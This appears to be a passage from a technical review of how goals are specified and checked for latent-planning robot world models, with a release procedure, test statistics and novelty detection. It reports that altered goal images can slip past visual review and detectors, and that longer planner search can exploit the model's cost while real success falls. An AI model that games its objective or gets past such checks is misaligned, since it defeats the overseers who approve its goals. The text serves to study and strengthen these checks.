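where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table of how quickly the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. They simulate training by adjusting *w* in whatever direction would earn more reward, one stage after another. The simulated agent then chooses between two objects and doing nothing, with probabilities proportional to e^value, where doing nothing has value 0. One set of 57 fitted parameters, mostly the entries of S, serves all 298 agents.

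The published fitted values can be used to predict how an agent trained only on red crosses will behave when given a blue cross and a red ring. The simulation ends with a value of 0.57 for the blue cross and −1.34 for the red ring. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross first in about 58% of episodes, the red ring first in about 9%, and neither in the remaining third.

| Prediction method | Prediction error (lower is better) | Preferred object correct, counting "neither" | Preferred object correct, two objects only |
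|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | – | – |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – | – |

Accuracy is lower in the last column probably because rescaling to the two objects magnifies small differences when an agent seldom reaches either, which brings more hard pairs into the count. The errors in the table are for the agents used in the fit. The error was almost the same, 0.153, on agents left out, so the method was not simply memorising. Parameters fitted on single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than assuming equal chances did, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378.

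The comparison with "only the last stage" matters most to anyone who inherits a trained agent. Predictions based on only the most recent goal are clearly worse than those based on the whole history. Knowing the order of the stages improved the predictions very little, although reversing the order noticeably changed the agent's preferences in some cases.

This evidence is encouraging but comes from a narrow setting. The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one maze game, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings about seeds suggest that an agent retrained with a different seed might behave differently, which the study couldn't detect.

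These agents also had no goal input. Each had its objective in its weights, so the results don't show how a goal vector for "red cross" would behave. A similar study could train one agent on vectors for many objects, give it the vector for a red cross in mazes that contain only a blue cross and a red ring, and see whether the training history predicts where it goes. Even if the predictions were very good, they would cover only the features on the experimenters' list, which here had four colours and six shapes.

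## Making the goal input readable and deciding when to rely on it

Designers can't test a goal vector in every situation, but they can let people state the goal in readable form and have a program turn it into the vector. They can also restrict the agent to situations like the ones they tested.

### A target pose in place of a goal image

Roboticists usually tell a robot where an object should go by giving its pose, meaning its position and often its orientation. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, built latent planners that accept a pose as the goal. The planners work much like LeWorldModel but use point clouds instead of camera images. A point cloud lists the 3D positions where a laser scanner's rays hit something, and in this work the scanner is simulated. Such a planner normally needs a scan of the finished scene as its goal.

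To avoid this, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network to turn a pose into a goal vector. Each training example uses two scans from one recording, 5 to 25 steps apart. The network receives the object's position in the later scan and the vector of the earlier scan, and learns to output the later scan's vector. In use, a person types the target position, the robot supplies the vector of the current scene, and the network outputs the goal vector.

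The network needs the current scene because a cube's position doesn't determine the rest of the scene, such as where the robot arm is. A network that receives only the position learns to output the average vector of all recorded scenes with the cube there. Oberweger and colleagues point out that this average may not match any real scene, so the planner may be unable to reach it.

The table gives planning success for one of their models, Point-Delta-JEPA, over ten sets of 50 attempts.

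| Goal input | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the goal scene | 100.0% | 76.8% | 71.2% | 84.2% |
| Pose and current scene | 100.0% | 77.8% | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Pose only | 100.0% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

The pose with the current scene did about as well as the scan on every task. The pose alone was enough on three tasks, where it specifies everything that moves. On Cube, where the pose doesn't specify the arm, leaving out the current scene lowered the success rate by about 10 points. Random actions solve 46% of the Cube episodes, so that drop is over a quarter of the planner's lead over random actions.

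In the recordings, every goal has the cube on the table. The researchers also requested 201 positions at five heights, up to 32 cm, with the cube starting in the gripper. At the heights above the table, the median error was 0.68 cm, compared with 0.67 cm when the planner received a simulated scan of the requested scene. This error is the cube's closest approach to its target, so a cube that passes through the target and moves on counts as a success. These heights were new as goals but perhaps not as states, because the recordings probably include cubes in mid-air while the arm carries them.

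At table height, the pose did worse than the scan. A cube at that height may be in the gripper or released, and the pose's three coordinates specify only where the cube should be, so a person reading them can't tell whether the robot should let go.

The planner compares all 192 numbers of the vector, so the arm position that the network filled in affects the match even though the request didn't specify it. The network also uses a fresh scan each time the robot plans, so the goal vector changes during a task while the request stays the same. A monitor should therefore compare the typed coordinates with the approved ones and use a probe to check that the vector still encodes them.

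### Goals made of object slots

A slot is a vector that stands for one component of a scene, ideally one object. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with 16 slots and 16 masks, which show where each slot's content appears. The same slots describe the current, predicted and goal images, so the planner can compare each component's predicted mask with its goal mask.

Slot-JEPA's planning objective includes how far a mask has to move. Suppose a mug's mask covers one square of a grid and the goal is either two or eight squares away. A square-by-square comparison gives the same error for both goals, because the masks don't overlap in either case. If the penalty for moving a mask is the squared distance, it is 4 in the first case and 64 in the second, so the penalty shows which goal is closer. Slot-JEPA also lets parts of a mask appear or vanish for a penalty, since objects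 can go out of view.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with goal images from three cameras. The table gives the number of successes. They started from V-JEPA 2.1, and the middle column gives the results when they replaced only its predictor with their own.

| Task (number of cases) | V-JEPA 2.1 | With the new predictor | Slot-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (18) | 13 | 16 | 18 |
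| Pick (30) | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Rotate (30) | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| Place (30) | 0 | 12 | 23 |
| All (108) | 38 | 63 | 93 |

The new predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 extra successes, and the slots and the new cost function together account for the other 30. On Rotate and Place, the other two methods had an advantage over Slot-JEPA because they received the true target position while the gripper was more than 30 cm away.

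The researchers also checked whether the cost falls as the robot gets closer to its goal. With costs computed from the real images, the rank correlation between cost and distance was 0.79 to 0.89 for Slot-JEPA, depending on the camera, and 0.35 to 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1. The distance measures how far the gripper's pose and opening are from their targets and doesn't include the object. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the cost guides the arm, but weak evidence that a low cost means the object is in the right state.

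A person can overlay the masks on the goal image to see which regions the planner treats as one component. But the slots are unlabeled, and Wen and colleagues note that one slot may merge several objects or capture only part of one. If a fork and a knife share a slot, swapping them barely changes the mask. The cost function also gives each slot a weight between 0.05 and 5, depending on how much its mask has to change, so a planner that uses these weights could be penalized very little for knocking over a glass that should have stayed in place.

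Other slot designs are easier to read. In *SCOUT* (2026), each slot has seven numbers that give an object's 3D centre, its 3D size and the probability that it exists. Fixed geometric rules then compute the relations between objects. Some slots stand for objects the camera can't see, which would help with a knife in a closed drawer, but their positions are guesses. *Slot-MPC* (2026) compares learned slot vectors directly, so a person could tell which object doesn't match the goal but not how it differs.

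### Pictures, sentences and lists that a person approves

An agent could decode its goal vector into a picture and wait for a person to approve it. The agent should then encode the approved picture and use the resulting vector as its goal. Otherwise it would pursue a different goal from the one the person approved.

Reviewers can catch errors in generated images. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a language model reviewed 7,032 generated goal images against the instruction and the starting image. It passed 90.7%, rejected 7.7% and was uncertain about the rest. According to its instructions, the review does not establish hidden physical state. A visual review also can't catch an image that someone has altered to encode a different goal.

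*VerifLM* (2026) uses the generated picture only as a first guess, because the image editor may distort shapes or draw objects that don't touch properly. A program estimates the object's pose from the picture, tries similar poses in a physics simulator, and keeps those that pass. The simulator can rule out a pose in which a cup would fall over, but it doesn't check whether the owner wanted the cup there.

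A sentence is the easiest goal to read, but Li's experiments with π0 showed that a policy can treat an object's name as the name of a place. *PROVE* (2026) instead uses sentences to judge the result. It turns an instruction into a list of success conditions and uses a generated goal image to make them more precise, for example by adding that the object must be fully inside, supported and released. The cube's coordinates couldn't express that last condition. *PROVE* then checks images of the final scene against the list.

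A list can also be the agent's only goal input. A program scores named concepts, such as "fork in drawer" and "drawer closed", and the policy must receive no other information about the goal. The scores themselves can carry unlisted information, because training may teach the policy to react differently to 0.91 and 0.93, so it is safer to round them to yes or no. A concept detector can be wrong, for instance by responding to shine instead of forks, but it is easier to test than a whole goal vector because the tester knows from its name what it should detect.

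### What a readable goal leaves out

The main objection to readable goals is that people can only ask for what the designers put on the list. The owner of the household robot may also care that the forks are dry and that the drawer doesn't jam. A photograph of a well-kept drawer may capture some of this without anyone naming it. The Minecraft results of Zhao and colleagues also support this objection, since their tuned goal vectors worked better than any prompt people had found.

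But a photograph helps only if the encoder keeps those details and the scoring rule gives them weight. The vector also contains unwanted details, which can do harm. The agents of Vélez García and colleagues did much better when they had to match a few marked quantities than when they had to match the whole state.

When success depends on a few measurable things, a readable goal is easier to check and may work better. A vector may do better when the owner wants something hard to put into words, such as a neat arrangement. The owner can also use both, letting the vector guide the robot but accepting the result only if it meets a list of conditions. The vector may then capture some of what the owner wants but the list leaves out.

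### A release procedure

Whichever input the designers choose, someone has to decide whether the robot may use it. Suppose the owner wants the robot to put forks in the left compartment of the drawer. A tester could work through these steps:

1. Write down the intended set before looking at any results. Use conditions that someone can measure, such as "every fork lies wholly in the left compartment". Include what doesn't matter, such as the lamp, and what must not change, such as the glasses on the counter. If the camera can't record a condition, such as cleanliness, choose another way to check it.
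2. Choose the test states. Draw one group at random from the scenes in which the robot will work, and use it to estimate error rates. Build another group by hand from near misses, moved objects and scenes with one change, and use it to find errors.
3. Set the tolerance on one batch of states and check it on another. If no tolerance separates right from wrong states, change the scoring rule or retrain the encoder. Adding measured physical states to the training, for example, raised planning success for Liu and colleagues.
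4. Search for false matches, using at least as much computation as the planner will use.
5. Log the readable goal, its source and the vector, with the versions of the encoder and the translating network, the scoring rule, the tolerance and the planner's settings. If any of these change, test again.
6. Define the region in which people may rely on the result, and decide what the robot does outside it.

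The fourth step should include running the planner itself, because a longer search can make its plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out the planner's current plan after each round of search. On a task in which a dot has to pass through a door, DINO-WM's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but on only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from at least one round succeeded on 122 of the problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those.

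The same happened to varying degrees in most of their 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. They suggest running this test on about 50 problems first. To fix the planner, they added a small network that estimates the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%.

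### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the tester draws 300 states at random, and the scoring rule agrees with the written set on every one. If the true mismatch rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true mismatch rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mismatches in 300 independently sampled states is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 0.049, and it is lower for higher rates. A tester who finds no mismatches can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. One mismatch in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 states without a mismatch.

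The limit holds only for states drawn the same way as the tested ones. If all 300 come from daytime scenes, it doesn't cover the evening. The draws also have to be independent, and 300 frames from ten recordings are closer to ten independent draws than to 300. The limit also doesn't cover states found by a planner's search, which can find rare false matches that a random sample misses.

A scoring rule can also have a low mismatch rate and still be useless. If only one random state in 1,000 meets the goal, a rule that rejects every state is wrong only 0.1% of the time, and it would pass the 300-state test about 74% of the time. The tester should therefore run two tests. The first checks whether the owner wants 300 states that the rule accepts, and the second checks whether the rule accepts 300 states that the owner wants. The best states for the first test are those in which the robot stopped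 because the rule scored the goal as met.

### Detecting unfamiliar goals

To stay inside the tested region, the robot has to recognise goals outside it. An off-distribution detector typically measures how far an input is from the nearest training examples, or how common similar examples are in the training data, and flags the input if the result crosses a threshold.

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), Jing and Boularias added a novelty detector to DINO-WM to keep the planner from choosing actions that take the model away from its training data. They reported that the resulting system made better use of limited training data than existing methods.

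Tian and colleagues tested how well such scores separate plans that fail from plans that work, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The distance from the predicted final state to its nearest training example scored 0.47 on the door task and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The planner had already searched for predictions that look like the goal, so the failing plans also ended in predicted states that looked ordinary.

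Those results are about plans, and a detector may work better on a goal that a person supplies, because no search has shaped that goal. But it would probably miss the altered goal images of Bhosikar and colleagues, because their vectors lie close to the vectors of ordinary scenes.

For goals, it matters whether the detector checks each quantity separately or all of them together. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) builds new tasks from familiar parts. In the recorded Push-T data, for example, the agent nearly always moves toward the block when it is far away, but in the new version it has to avoid the block. Every new task passed separate checks on each quantity's range, its distance from the average and how common its values were. All the types of world model tested still did worse on the new tasks, as did models given the true state instead of images. Checking the agent's position,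 the block's position and the action together can reveal such unfamiliar combinations.

Checking each quantity separately can also raise false alarms. Oberweger and colleagues' planner brought the cube within 4 cm of the target in 97% of attempts at heights that had never been goals in the recordings. A detector that only compared goal heights with those in the recordings would have rejected all of these goals.

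Distance from the training data predicts average success. *ATLAS* (2026) sorted test episodes by how far the states on a successful path were from the training states, and compared the nearer half with the farther half. On Two-Room, LeWorldModel succeeded in 74.8% of the nearer episodes and 41.2% of the farther ones, but the gap on Push-T was only about six points. If the robot refused the farther half on Two-Room, it would give up many tasks it could do and still fail about a quarter of those it accepted.

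The goal state also needs checking, because it may be missing from the recorded data. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which every recording ended when the agent touched the goal, so the goal never appeared as a starting state in 200,000 recorded steps. The position decoded for the goal state was 10.5 grid cells off, and planning never succeeded, although the usual accuracy measures looked perfect. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, planning always succeeded. Counting how often the goal appeared as a starting state would have revealed the problem. A detector that examines only the goal vector might have missed it, because the encoder may have placed that vector among those of ordinary states.

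The tester can use these results to define the region. The training data should include the goal state and the combinations of quantities on the way to it. The tester can then group the test episodes by distance from the training data and draw the boundary where success falls below the level the owner needs. For the household robot, the region might be this kitchen, in daylight or lamplight, with up to twelve metal forks and an open drawer. If the owner buys plastic forks, the robot should ask before putting them away, and the tester should add plastic forks to the test states.
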